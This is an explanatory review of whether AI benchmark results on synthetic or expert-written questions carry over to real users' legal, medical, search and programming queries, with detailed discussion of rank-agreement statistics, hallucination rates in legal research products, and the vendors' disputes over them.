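| The tenant is moving out, and the landlord was showing the apartment to someone else | Written notice is unnecessary if the landlord came between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. and made a reasonable effort to tell the tenant first |
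| The tenant has to share a kitchen with the landlord, who lives there | The Act does not apply, so the tenant can't rely on its notice rule |
| The home is outside Ontario | Another law applies, with its own notice rule and exceptions |

A good reply to the short message would say that landlords usually have to give notice, name the main exceptions, and ask where the tenant lives and why the landlord came in. A flat "no" is correct for the test item but would be overconfident here. An assistant that knows the 24-hour rule can pass the test item, but to answer the message well it also has to notice which facts are missing. Legal experts who reviewed chatbot answers for *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) found that the chatbots failed to ask for facts needed for a sound legal analysis.

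People can leave out a fact that changes the answer to their question. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, imagine someone who has lost a US federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. The usual limit is 30 days, but it is 60 when a federal agency is a party. The test item names the agency, but a person might write only "I lost my federal case", and an assistant could then quote the real 30-day rule and still get the deadline wrong.

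Clients also get facts wrong. For *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 25 legal experts took 461 Chinese and US court cases and wrote each important fact twice, as the client believed it and as the court recorded it. On average, 69% of the facts in a case were in dispute. The share is probably lower in ordinary queries, because published judgments often come from cases where the parties disagreed about what happened. Still, a test that supplies only the court's version can't show whether an assistant would question the client's version.

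It is hard to say how often missing facts matter in real use. About 70% of the Czech queries contained no facts about the user's situation, but many of those asked what a legal term meant and needed none. Paruchuri and colleagues give examples but no rate. In one, a patient asks how to lower a laboratory value and mentions only later that a clinician had called it genetic and said nothing could be done. Users may also not know the relevant facts. About one in seven Copilot conversations about symptoms or conditions concerned someone else, such as a child or an ageing parent.

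Roy Chowdhury and Garimella offer the best numerical evidence. They had a model rate the safety of ChatGPT's answers, first using only the recent conversation and then adding details from the user's earlier conversations. About a quarter of the conversations first rated low-risk became high-risk when the model was given details such as the user's ulcer. The figure covers only the 5,657 conversations with a useful history, which already looked riskier than average, and no clinician confirmed the second ratings. The change in wording or marking instructions between the two rounds may also have contributed to the shift. Even so, a shift this large suggests that the right answer often depends on something outside the question.

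Real queries can also contain too much information. The median Czech query had 117 characters, but the longest had 8,499, and some users pasted in documents or whole email exchanges. An assistant then has to work out which details matter, whereas the writer of a test item has usually done that already.

### Leading questions and false assumptions

People often suggest an answer when they ask a question. Paruchuri and colleagues looked for leading questions about treatment, such as whether a particular drug would work for a condition rather than which drug would be best. About 23% of messages asking for treatment recommendations were leading. Many of these are harmless, since the suggested drug may be a good choice. Two clinicians each reviewed 75 of them and judged 26 and 28 to be about inappropriate treatments, but only 18 were judged so by both. After allowing for messages that the model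 had wrongly labelled as leading, roughly 5% of treatment messages would suggest a treatment that both clinicians rejected, and about 10% would suggest one that at least one clinician rejected.

A false-premise question goes further and assumes something untrue. For *MedRedFlag*, Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) searched for these in r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer medical questions. In one of their illustrations, a person who has found a small bump under the arm asks for the best treatment for lymphoma. They used a model to compare each patient's question with the one the clinician answered, and to flag cases where the clinician had corrected an assumption. Clinicians did this when patients had settled on the wrong diagnosis, missed an emergency, wanted help with something dangerous or asked for a prediction nobody could have given.

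The search found 1,103 questions in 33,090 usable exchanges, or 3.3%. The true share is quite uncertain because a physician checked only 60 of the exchanges the model had not flagged. The physician found one missed case, which is compatible with a true share of about 3% to 12%. The search would also miss any false assumption that the clinician let pass.

Every question in *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains a false assumption by design. The researchers began with 25 real questions from CancerCare, a support organisation, and noticed that models often answered without correcting patients' mistakes. They then collected 994 myths about cancer and had models write patient questions around them. They had models answer these questions in separate runs, and a question went into the main set only if the answer failed to recognise the false assumption. After the researchers balanced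 the categories, physicians reviewed 888 questions and kept 585.

The failure rate on these questions can't predict the rate for cancer patients in general, because the researchers selected questions that contained false assumptions and led to failures. The physicians also removed questions that lacked important details, such as the patient's age when it affects whether surgery is possible. A real patient may well leave out their age, and the assistant would have to ask for it.

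### Follow-up messages

Many tests grade one answer to one question. But 45% of the health conversations that Paruchuri and colleagues collected had more than one user message, and 18% had at least four. The conversations in Mohseni and Spanakis's sample had a median of two user messages, and the median message had 51 words. In 31.4% of the 972 conversations that sought legal guidance, the request came after the opening message, according to a model's labels that nobody checked. For example, someone might ask for a translation of a letter from an immigration office, then ask whether they could be deported.

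The product also affects these figures. The Czech service didn't allow follow-up questions. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), an experiment that gave patients access to a chatbot in connection with a medical visit, 81.5% of conversations had just one message and one reply.

Extra messages could raise or lower the error rate. The user may supply a missing fact or challenge a mistake, but the assistant may also build on an earlier error or forget what the user said. Synthetic tests can include some of these exchanges. In DLawBench, a model plays a client who may be cooperative, dependent, withdrawn or adversarial, and the assistant can question that client for up to ten turns before writing its analysis. The client's behaviour is simulated, but a tester can at least see whether the assistant asks for the missing facts.

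### Whose questions are missing

Companies have good reason not to publish their logs. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found that about 21% of 179,057 ChatGPT conversations contained personal health information, and 632 contained a direct clinical identifier such as a patient number. Deleting names doesn't always protect people, because a detailed account of a divorce or a rare illness may still identify them. The Czech queries contained a "staggering" amount of personal detail when Kuk prepared them to share with Harasta.

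Collections that depend on consent may miss sensitive questions. Paruchuri and colleagues point out that people may hold back when they know researchers will publish their conversations. Someone facing deportation or hiding from an abusive partner may not take part at all, and their questions could be among those where a wrong answer does the most harm. Researchers can't tell from the conversations they do collect whether the missing ones would have higher or lower error rates.

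Uploaded documents are also scarce. Only 1.4% of the legal conversations from WildChat mainly asked the model to review a document, but people using a free chat service that publishes their conversations have little reason to share a contract. Sambara and colleagues removed posts that seemed to depend on images they no longer had. Yet almost 10% of Copilot's health conversations involved medical paperwork, and these were especially common on desktop computers. A set of typed questions can't measure how often an assistant misreads a scanned lease or a table of blood results.

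The public collections also lack questions from professionals who pay for specialised tools. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded business and educational accounts, and none of the collections contains a law firm's searches in a commercial research product or a hospital pharmacist's questions to an in-house assistant. These professionals know which facts matter and may state them clearly, so the questions experts write for tests could be much closer to theirs than to a tenant's. Vendors and employers could check this against their own logs, but outside researchers can't check it using the public collections.

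## Do results on synthetic questions carry over to real ones?

Anyone with a few hundred real queries can test whether synthetic results carry over by running the same systems on those queries and on a synthetic set. If the systems rank in the same order on both, the synthetic set supports claims about how the systems compare. Claims about how often a system hallucinates also require the scores to match. Most studies of this kind evaluate search engines or the search step of RAG systems, so they measure how often a system finds the right document, not how often it hallucinates.

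### Measuring agreement on order

Researchers usually measure agreement on order with Kendall's tau. They take every possible pair of systems and count the pairs that both question sets put in the same order ($C$) and the pairs that they put in opposite orders ($D$). If there are no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Here are invented error rates for four assistants:

| Assistant | Synthetic questions | Real queries |
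|---|---|---|
| P | 10% | 3% |
| Q | 15% | 6% |
| R | 20% | 5% |
| S | 30% | 9% |

Only Q and R are in a different order in the two sets. The other five of the six pairs are in the same order, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A tau of 1 means the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and unrelated orders average 0. The share of swapped pairs is $(1-\tau)/2$, here one in six. Like the correlations discussed earlier, tau doesn't depend on the level of the rates, so it would still be 0.67 if every synthetic rate doubled.

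Tau also depends on which systems are compared. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) re-examines a ranking of 75 search systems in which human and automatic marking agreed with a tau of 0.89. Without the 15 worst systems, tau fell to 0.84, which means the two methods ordered about 8% of pairs differently. Very bad systems are easy to tell from good ones on almost any test, so a buyer choosing among decent products should expect less agreement than a tau that includes very bad systems suggests.

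### Evidence from search engines

In an early comparison, *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation*, Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues (2024) ranked 31 search systems from the 2023 TREC Deep Learning Track competition on 51 real queries and again on 31 synthetic ones. To make each synthetic query, they took a random passage from the web and had GPT-4 or a smaller model write a query that the passage would answer. Professional assessors threw out about two-thirds of these queries and marked the search results for the rest. Tau between the two rankings was 0.82, which means that the order of about 9% of system pairs differed between them.

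That agreement depended on thorough marking. When Rahmani and colleagues counted only the original passage as relevant, which they call sparse judgments, tau fell to 0.16. The two sets then disagreed on 42% of pairs of systems, close to the 50% expected by chance. The assessors had found an average of more than 70 at least loosely relevant passages per synthetic query, and a system that put a different good passage first got no credit. The same problem could arise in a legal test that generated each question from one court judgment and treated every other judgment as wrong. When GPT-4 marked all the results, tau was much higher, at 0.86. The scores themselves matched less well than the rankings, because systems of every type tended to do better on the synthetic queries.

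The prompt used to write synthetic queries can greatly affect how closely their results match those from real ones. In *Tip of the Tongue Query Elicitation for Simulated Evaluation*, He, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran 40 search systems on real forum posts by people describing films whose titles they had forgotten, and on posts that GPT-4o wrote about the same films. The tau between the two system rankings was 0.14 with one prompt and 0.76 with another. The better prompt included a summary of the film and 14 rules, some of which told GPT-4o to sound unsure and get a few details wrong.

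He and colleagues could identify the better prompt only because they had real posts to compare with. That prompt did somewhat worse on posts about landmarks and people, with taus between 0.57 and 0.70. The team had also deliberately damaged some of the 40 systems, which makes agreement easier. Posts that hired participants wrote after seeing film stills reached taus of 0.61 to 0.64, but they were compared with a different set of forum posts. Human authorship doesn't guarantee a better match, so questions that experts write for a legal or medical test may not match real ones better than synthetic questions do.

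Model-written queries can contain knowledge the searcher lacks. *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (Ma, Wanyan and colleagues, 2026) describes a search on behalf of a friend who is worried about mad cow disease after a trip to Britain. A person might type "mad cow disease symptoms in humans", but a model wrote a query about prion disease and "classic vs variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob", terms the searcher would probably learn from the results. With a plain prompt, a third of the model-written queries contained at least one such suspect term, and instructing the model to avoid them reduced that to a fifth. Human annotators thought that just under half of the suspect terms they checked would have required research.

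This explanation accounts for very little of the gap between synthetic and real results. Ma and colleagues found that these terms explained less than 2% of the variation in search scores, and that the direction of the gap depended on the scoring. Model-written queries from the plain prompt scored lower than human ones (0.16 against 0.20) on a measure that counts unmarked documents as irrelevant, but higher (0.21 against 0.17) on a measure that tolerates missing marks.

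### A chatbot for students

*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) tested the search half of a RAG chatbot for students at Warsaw University of Technology. Google's Gemini Notebook generated 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents. Another 322 questions came from a survey in which 89 students wrote down what they had recently needed to know. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words, and the students' questions averaged 6.8. For example, one generated question was about the administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester, while students wrote questions like "Timetable?"

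Almost half of the student questions (49%) had no single page that answered them. Some needed live data or personal details, and others were too vague. Kucia and Gawlik left these out of the search test and counted how often the right page appeared in the top five results for the other 165:

| Search method | Synthetic questions | Student questions | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, first database | 82.0% | 52.7% | 0.33 |
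| Dense, second database | 84.9% | 54.5% | 1.57 |
| Hybrid, second database | 89.6% | 52.7% | 2.70 |

Every method did far worse on the student questions. The drop remained after Kucia and Gawlik controlled for topic, and it appeared in six of the seven largest topics that the sets shared, so a different mix of topics can't explain it. In the notation used earlier, $d_t$ differed from $e_t$, so reweighting the synthetic questions to match students' interests would not have closed the gap. The larger size of the synthetic set doesn't explain the drop either, because the hybrid method scored at least 82% in each of 1,000 random samples of 165 synthetic questions.

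Dense search converts the question and each page into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and returns the pages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Hybrid search adds BM25, which finds pages that share exact words with the question. A long question generated from a page is likely to reuse the page's vocabulary, so word matching helps to find that page. Word matching helps less with a question like "Timetable?", because that word may appear on dozens of pages. This explanation is plausible, and rerunning the search with shorter synthetic questions would test it.

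The student set shows a tie, since the difference between 54.5% and 52.7% is three of its 165 questions. Kucia and Gawlik go too far in calling this an inverted ranking. Even so, a team that relied on the synthetic scores would have chosen the slowest method and got no visible benefit for actual students.

The student scores are also hard to interpret on their own. A system that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages would score 54.5%, the same as the best search method. That system would score only 23% on the synthetic set. One page, the academic calendar, was the right answer to a quarter of the 165 student questions, so a search method's score could move by up to 25 points depending on how well it handles that page. A firm whose staff keep asking about the same few documents could see similar swings in its scores.

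There are several reasons not to apply these numbers to law or medicine. People may write less in a survey than they would to a chatbot, and 322 questions from 89 students are not independent. Timetables and exam dates are not specialist subjects, and a pharmacist's questions could be much closer to the generated ones. Most importantly, when no page is found, the model might abstain or make something up, so a failed search is not necessarily a hallucination. The model's behaviour on the 49% of questions with no suitable page could matter more than anything in the table.

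### Search settings and answer-writing models

*Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) also covers the written answers. It used four datasets, each with about 100 human questions. Two drew on Wikipedia. The other two contained questions that people had asked internal assistants at the software company Pegasystems, one set about a product and the other about sales. The Pegasystems sets are the most relevant here, since crowdworkers wrote the questions in one of the Wikipedia sets for a test. GPT-4o generated 100 questions and reference answers from each collection of documents.

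In the first experiment, four versions of a RAG system used the same model but retrieved different amounts of text. Synthetic and human questions mostly ranked them alike. The average rank correlation (tau) was 0.84 on one measure of word overlap with the reference answer, and 0.67 on both a second overlap measure and a measure of similarity in meaning. It was only 0.08 on one of the model-marked scores, which measures whether the search put the most useful text first. Four versions make only six pairs, so swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers tau from 1 to 0.67. The order was also fairly easy to get right, because versions that retrieved more text generally did better on both kinds of question.

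The second experiment kept the search fixed and changed the model that wrote the answers. Van Elburg and colleagues compared five models, all now old, and found that their rankings on synthetic and real questions often differed, with some negative taus. This is the more worrying result for a law firm or hospital, because commercial assistants often run on different models.

One possible cause is that the two sets demand different kinds of work. Real questions tended to be broad or vague, while GPT-4o asked about specifics, such as which award an actor won at a particular festival. In *WixQA*, Cohen, Burg and colleagues (2025) built test sets from the help pages of the website builder Wix. Answering 27% of the real customer questions required more than one help article, but none of the generated questions did, because a model wrote each one from a single article. Skill at combining sources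 would therefore not improve a system's score on the generated set, though a legal question may require combining a statute, its amendment and a later judgment.

The other suspected cause is stylistic bias. GPT-4o wrote both the synthetic questions and the reference answers, so scores based on wording may favour models that write as it does, including GPT-4o itself, which was one of the five models. Style in the reference answers can't fully explain the inconsistent rankings, because scores that ignored those answers also produced them. But those scores came from GPT-4o-mini, another of the five. AI style may also have affected the human side, because experts produced the reference answers for the two company sets by editing AI answers. Van Elburg and colleagues offer both causes as possibilities, and their experiment can't separate them.

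Other evidence that test sets favour the model that wrote them is mixed. Rahmani and colleagues found little sign of it in 2024. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the same competition and concluded that GPT-4's queries and marks did favour search systems built on GPT models. Its statistical model supports this for GPT-4's marks on one measure of search quality (p = 0.006) but not on the other (p = 0.25), and doesn't test whether GPT-4's queries had the same effect. The paper has firmer evidence that GPT-4 marked documents higher than human assessors did, by about a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 3, which raises scores but need not change how the systems rank.

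Stylistic bias should be a smaller problem on a test like AA-Omniscience, whose questions GPT-5 drafted, because short, exact answers can't vary much in style. It could be a larger problem for legal memos or advice to patients.

### Simulated users

Some tests replace the list of questions with a model that plays the user and replies to the assistant. Outside medicine, the largest comparison of these simulated users with people is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). It used τ-bench, a customer service test with 165 tasks in which an assistant has to handle a customer's request, such as changing a flight or returning a purchase, within company rules. The team had 451 people play the customer and then had 31 models do the same, always with the same assistant.

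The assistant completed 63.6% of tasks when people played the customer. It did better with most general-purpose models in that role, and its success rate reached 77.8% with some of them. Simulated customers tended to give all the details at once and stay polite. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short and 49% were polite, compared with 29% and 15% for people. Simulated customers like these would rarely hold back an important fact until asked, as a tenant might with a burst pipe.

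Zhou and colleagues tried to make the simulation more human by giving one model a persona based on what they had learned about people's behaviour. On 50 tasks, some of the model's habits moved closer to human ones, but the overall resemblance and the match in success rates both got worse.

Simulated and real success rates can be close on average but far apart on particular tasks. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) selected 18 shopping tasks from τ-bench, spread evenly from ones the assistant had failed in all five simulated runs to ones it had always completed. The simulated average was therefore 50%, and with people in the United States the assistant succeeded 45% of the time. But it succeeded 31% of the time on the tasks it had always failed in simulation, and only 39% of the time on tasks with a simulated rate of 60%. Chance explains some of the first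 gap, because an assistant that fails a task five times in a row may still succeed on the sixth try, but it explains the second less easily.

The assistant also succeeded more often with speakers of Standard American English (51%) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39%), and the simulation was less accurate for the second group. Changing only the model that simulated the customer moved the success rate on the full set of shopping tasks from 67% to 76%.

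These studies provide little evidence about ranking, because neither was designed to compare several assistants with people. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) comes closer, using 909 conversations in which people used AI for maths tutoring or to write documents. It tested whether simulated users rated the assistants as people had. When the simulations included profiles of the users' backgrounds and writing styles, Spearman's rho, another measure of agreement on order, was 0.7. That is useful for a rough ranking, but a user's rating is not a count of errors, and a confident false answer can please someone who doesn't know it is false.

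### Invented software packages

Similar systems, such as one model with several different search settings, often rank in the same order on synthetic and real questions. The ranking is less reliable when the underlying models differ. Scores differed between synthetic and real conditions in nearly every comparison, and the size of the difference varied with the system and the task, so no single correction would convert one score into the other.

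Almost none of this work measures hallucination. The closest measure is a score that van Elburg and colleagues used for whether the retrieved text supports the answer. It ranked search settings consistently across synthetic and human questions, but it did not rank answer-writing models consistently. Other researchers have measured hallucination only in real conversations. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025), for example, reports hallucinations in 163 of 400 real dialogues, but without a matching synthetic set, such a figure can't show whether synthetic results carry over to real questions.

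*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) makes a rare direct comparison of real and synthetic questions, in programming. AI models sometimes tell a developer to install a software package that does not exist, and an attacker can register the invented name and publish malware under it. In April 2026, Churilov gave five models 20,163 questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow and 19,806 model-written ones. Invented packages made up 2.3% and 3.1% of all package mentions in the two Stack Overflow subsets, and 4.8% and 5.4% in the two model-written subsets. The synthetic questions were therefore harder in this study, whereas in most of the search studies they were easier.

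The order of the models changed as well. These are the rates for one subset of each kind:

| Model | Stack Overflow questions | Model-written questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.8% | 6.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.0% | 6.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.5% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.2% | 5.7% |

Seven of the ten pairs of models swap order, which gives a tau of −0.4. In each of the other two subsets, five pairs swap, four agree and one is tied on the model-written questions. A developer who chose GPT-5.4-mini for its low rate on Stack Overflow questions would have rejected it on the synthetic ones. Refusals may explain part of this, since GPT-5.4-mini gave no usable code for 32% of all prompts, and the rate excludes those prompts. Without GPT-5.4-mini, three of the remaining six pairs in the table still swap, though some of the gaps between models are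 small enough to be chance.

Churilov suggests that synthetic questions differ from what the models saw in training, and concludes that rates on Stack Overflow questions are a lower bound for real use. This doesn't follow, because developers' everyday questions could be easier than forum posts, which people often write after simpler attempts have failed. But the models may have seen these posts in training, which would make the Stack Overflow rates too low.

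Churilov could check thousands of answers with little effort because a program can look up a package name in a registry. That method doesn't work for legal or medical answers, because someone with training usually has to work out the right answer first, as with CanLegalRAGBench, the Canadian legal test.

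## What have tests of legal AI established?

Marking legal answers takes a trained person's time, so an early large test used questions that a program could mark. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) used templates to generate a huge number of questions about US court cases, such as which judge wrote an opinion. They put these to general-purpose chatbots and checked the answers against existing case records. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a later study by several of the same researchers, reports that average hallucination rates in the earlier test ranged from 58% to 82%. The chatbots did worse on cases from lower courts than on Supreme Court cases, and worse on what a court had held than on basic facts about a case.

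Those rates are out of date, because the chatbots are obsolete and had no legal database to search. They were never a good guide to lawyers' work, because few lawyers would ask a chatbot for a judge's name or a date when they have the name of the case and can open it and read both at the top. Magesh and colleagues concede that a test of this kind misses the benefits and risks of everyday use.

### Three research products

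Magesh and colleagues tested three RAG products sold to lawyers. Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, and AI-Assisted Research, from Thomson Reuters's Westlaw service, search large collections of cases and statutes. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, searches only the company's guides and articles about legal practice. For comparison, the researchers ran GPT-4 without retrieval and instructed it not to hedge unless necessary.

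The researchers used 202 questions. The largest group covers general research, such as the four factors in the fair use test. In a second group, the answer depends on place or date, such as whether employers in one federal appeals region must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. The false-premise questions include a request for a case in which a pedestrian stole sunlight from someone's solar panels. Factual recall questions ask for the author, year or citation of a randomly chosen case, much like the earlier template questions. Forty questions came word for word from a bar exam course and an existing benchmark, and the researchers wrote or adapted the rest. They registered the list before the test, so they couldn't pick questions because a product had answered them wrongly.

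An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained any false statement, even an immaterial one, or if it cited a source that did not support a key claim. It counted as incomplete if the product declined, missed the question or gave key claims without a source. The remaining answers were accurate. The first four rows show hallucination rates by type of question:

| | Questions | Lexis+ AI | Ask Practical Law AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | GPT-4 |
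|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General research | 80 | 20% | 14% | 34% | 43% |
| Place or date | 70 | 19% | 26% | 41% | 49% |
| False premise | 22 | 18% | 5% | 23% | 9% |
| Factual recall | 30 | 3% | 13% | 17% | 57% |
| **All hallucinated** | 202 | 17% | 17% | 33% | 43% |
| **All incomplete** | 202 | 18% | 63% | 25% | 8% |
| **All accurate** | 202 | 65% | 20% | 42% | 49% |

Many of the hallucinated answers cited real cases. In one answer, Westlaw's tool described the Supreme Court as having treated the return of collateral as a return of part of a fraudulent loan, and cited the judgment in which the court held the opposite. Lexis+ AI presented a California rule on vehicle searches as good law and cited the case that had overturned it. A lawyer who clicked either link would find a real judgment and have to read it to discover the mistake.

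This is very strong evidence that these products sometimes hallucinate. Magesh and colleagues pasted questions into each product's chat window, as a customer would, and read the cited sources themselves. They also published examples that anyone with access to a law library can check.

There is good evidence for ranking one pair of products. Westlaw's tool hallucinated more often than Lexis+ AI on all four types of question, so a different mix of the four would not reverse their order. Westlaw's tool also wrote longer answers, averaging 350 words against 219, which gave it more chances to make a mistake. If Lexis+ AI had written answers that long, its hallucination rate would have risen from 17% to about 25%, assuming that its errors were independent of one another and stayed as frequent per word, so length could explain about half of the gap between the two tools.

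Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both had an overall hallucination rate of 17%, but the tie is misleading because Ask Practical Law AI gave so many incomplete answers that it had few chances to hallucinate. Among complete answers, it hallucinated in 46%, compared with 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw's tool and 47% for GPT-4. These figures are more relevant than the overall rates to a lawyer who has just received a full answer.

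The strictest marking rule made little difference. Magesh and colleagues counted a case citation as wrong if it lacked a required detail such as the court, which is more a formatting error than an invention. But only ten questions asked for a citation, and without them the hallucination rate for Westlaw's tool would still be 32%.

The study can't show how often legal AI tools hallucinate in real use. In discussing its limitations, the researchers wrote that the rate across real legal queries is unknown and that they did not intend their figure as an unbiased estimate of it. They wanted to test vendors' claims that RAG had solved the problem. They made the questions hard because lawyers most need research on hard questions, and added that only the vendors know what customers really ask.

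The abstract is less careful and states that the tools hallucinate "between 17% and 33% of the time". *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) cites the study as finding errors in about one in six queries. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites it as finding hallucinations on 17% to 33% of queries. Neither passage mentions that the researchers had chosen hard queries.

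### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, in May 2024, covered only Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI. Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to Westlaw's tool. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reported critics' complaints that the researchers had compared a general research product with a library of how-to guides. Thomson Reuters' *AI on Trial* similarly explained that the company had designed Ask Practical Law AI to decline questions unrelated to its content.

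One critic, Greg Lambert of the law firm Jackson Walker, tried an example from the paper on Westlaw's tool. The question asked why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage case. She had actually joined the majority. Ask Practical Law AI had accepted the false premise, but Westlaw's tool corrected it. Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to Westlaw's tool, which hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI but also gave about twice as many accurate answers. The criticism of the comparison was fair, but Lambert's single success could not establish the tool's error rate.

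LexisNexis disputed the hallucination rate reported in the Stanford study. Its chief product officer, Jeff Pfeifer, said in a statement published in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) that the company's own analysis "suggests a much lower rate of hallucination". The statement did not include that rate, the number of questions or how the answers were marked. Pfeifer also told LawNext that the researchers had taken a "wider position" on what counts as a hallucination.

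The definition of hallucination matters here. LexisNexis promised only that its linked citations were free of hallucinations, and it can keep that promise by linking to a real case even when the case does not support the answer. When someone asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it named one and gave a real citation to an opinion by a different judge. That answer would pass a test that checks only whether the cited case exists, but it would mislead a lawyer.

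The meaning of "hallucination" is also unclear in statements from Thomson Reuters. In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024), Mike Dahn, who heads Westlaw product management, prefers "errors" because people often use "hallucination" only for fabrications. He had earlier said in a podcast that RAG reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero". In context, he was talking mainly about invented cases and statutes, a much narrower claim than the one Magesh and colleagues tested.

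In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, LexisNexis used the study's comparison between products to advertise that Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers at more than three times the rate of Ask Practical Law AI. A company can consistently accept a ranking and reject the rates behind it. But the advertisement relied on the measure that favoured LexisNexis most, since the two products hallucinated equally often across all the questions.

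Dahn gave the most specific reply, in a post for Thomson Reuters in June 2024. He wrote that the company had tested Westlaw's tool on hundreds of real legal research questions and found it about 90% accurate "based on how our customers use it". Two lawyers graded each result, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the study had found more errors partly because it included types of question that the company rarely or never saw.

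The published results give little support to that explanation, though it is reasonable in principle. The questions that seem most likely to be rare are those with false premises and those asking for the year or author of a case. Westlaw's tool did better on those than on ordinary research questions, so leaving both groups out raises its hallucination rate from 33% to 37%. Magesh and colleagues also split the questions into 15 narrower tasks. Apart from two questions about the fictional judge, the tool was accurate on at most 70% of the questions in any task, so no plausible mix of the same questions would produce 90% accuracy.

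If both figures are right, either customers' questions are easier than the study's questions of the same type, or the company's lawyers marked more leniently. Many of the study's questions came from Supreme Court cases or disagreements between appeals courts, while a lawyer's ordinary question may have a settled answer. In the study, one immaterial falsehood was also enough to fail an entire answer, and the company may not have been as strict. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is correct, because Thomson Reuters published neither the questions nor the marks and didn't explain how it chose the questions.

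The company could have used its search records to give a better answer. By October 2024, customers had run more than 2.5 million searches with the tool, according to Thomson Reuters (2024). The company could have published the share of searches of each type and the error rate for each without revealing any client's question. Its own accuracy figure also implies that the tool makes errors in actual use. If 90% of the answers to those searches were accurate, about 250,000 were inaccurate.

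These results describe the products as they were in spring 2024. LexisNexis released a new version of Lexis+ AI just after the tests, so the rates and the products' ranking may have changed.

### Another set of expert questions

Das and colleagues tested whether results on one set of legal questions would hold on another. They analysed eight RAG systems, which paired each of two search methods (BM25, which matches words, and E5, a form of dense search) with each of four language models. The main benchmark has 317 expert-validated questions, 149 about the GDPR (the European Union's data protection law) and 168, in French, about Luxembourg's civil code. They then ran six of the systems on 142 new questions written by an outside legal expert, half on each body of law.

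On the main benchmark, between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one hallucinated claim, depending on the system and the body of law. The claim-level rates ran from 1.2% to 17.9%. For example, the combination of BM25 and GPT-5 made an average of 18 claims per GDPR answer. Only 1.5% of its claims were hallucinated, but 20% of its answers contained at least one. Here are the answer-level rates for the six systems on both sets:

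| System | GDPR, benchmark | GDPR, new questions | Civil code, benchmark | Civil code, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Llama 3 8B | 29.5% | 42.3% | 45.8% | 40.8% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 30.9% | 18.3% | 15.5% | 9.9% |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 20.1% | 22.5% | 8.3% | 33.8% |
| E5 + Llama 3 8B | 48.3% | 25.4% | 32.1% | 33.8% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 20.1% | 4.2% | 9.5% | 8.5% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 36.2% | 18.3% | 22.0% | 25.4% |

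Das and colleagues overstate how consistent the system rankings are and how well the patterns generalise. E5 with GPT-4 did well in all four columns, and the systems built on Llama 3 8B, a small open model, usually did badly. But on the GDPR, five of the 15 pairs of systems swap places between the two sets, and another two are tied on one of them. On the civil code, three pairs swap, all involving BM25 with GPT-5, which had the lowest rate on the benchmark and tied for the second-highest on the new questions. The mix of questions can't fully explain this change, because the system's rate on general research questions alone rose from 10% to 31%.

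These rates are also hard to trust because they are inconsistent with their definitions. Das and colleagues report an ordinary hallucination rate, which counts claims that the evidence contradicts or fails to support, and a strict rate, which counts only contradictions. The strict rate should therefore never be higher, but it is in ten of the 28 answer-level comparisons. For E5 with GPT-4 on the new GDPR questions, the ordinary rate is 4.2% and the strict rate is 18.3%. One possible cause is that the two rates compare claims with different reference texts. The choice of rate also changes which system ranks best. On the new civil code questions, BM25 with GPT-5 has one of the worst ordinary rates but the best strict rate.

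The benchmark also labels each question as one that a legal expert, a civil officer or a citizen might ask. Across both bodies of law, the hallucination rate was lower for citizens' questions than for experts' in 12 of 16 comparisons. Das and colleagues report that non-experts' questions were particularly hard for the systems, and some systems did do much worse on them. BM25 with Llama 3 8B, for example, hallucinated in 80% of answers to citizens' civil code questions, compared with 26% for experts' questions. The citizens' questions were mostly about simple facts, such as the age at which a child can consent to data processing. A real citizen might ask something much vaguer and leave out many of the facts, as in the earlier example of the tenant and the landlord.

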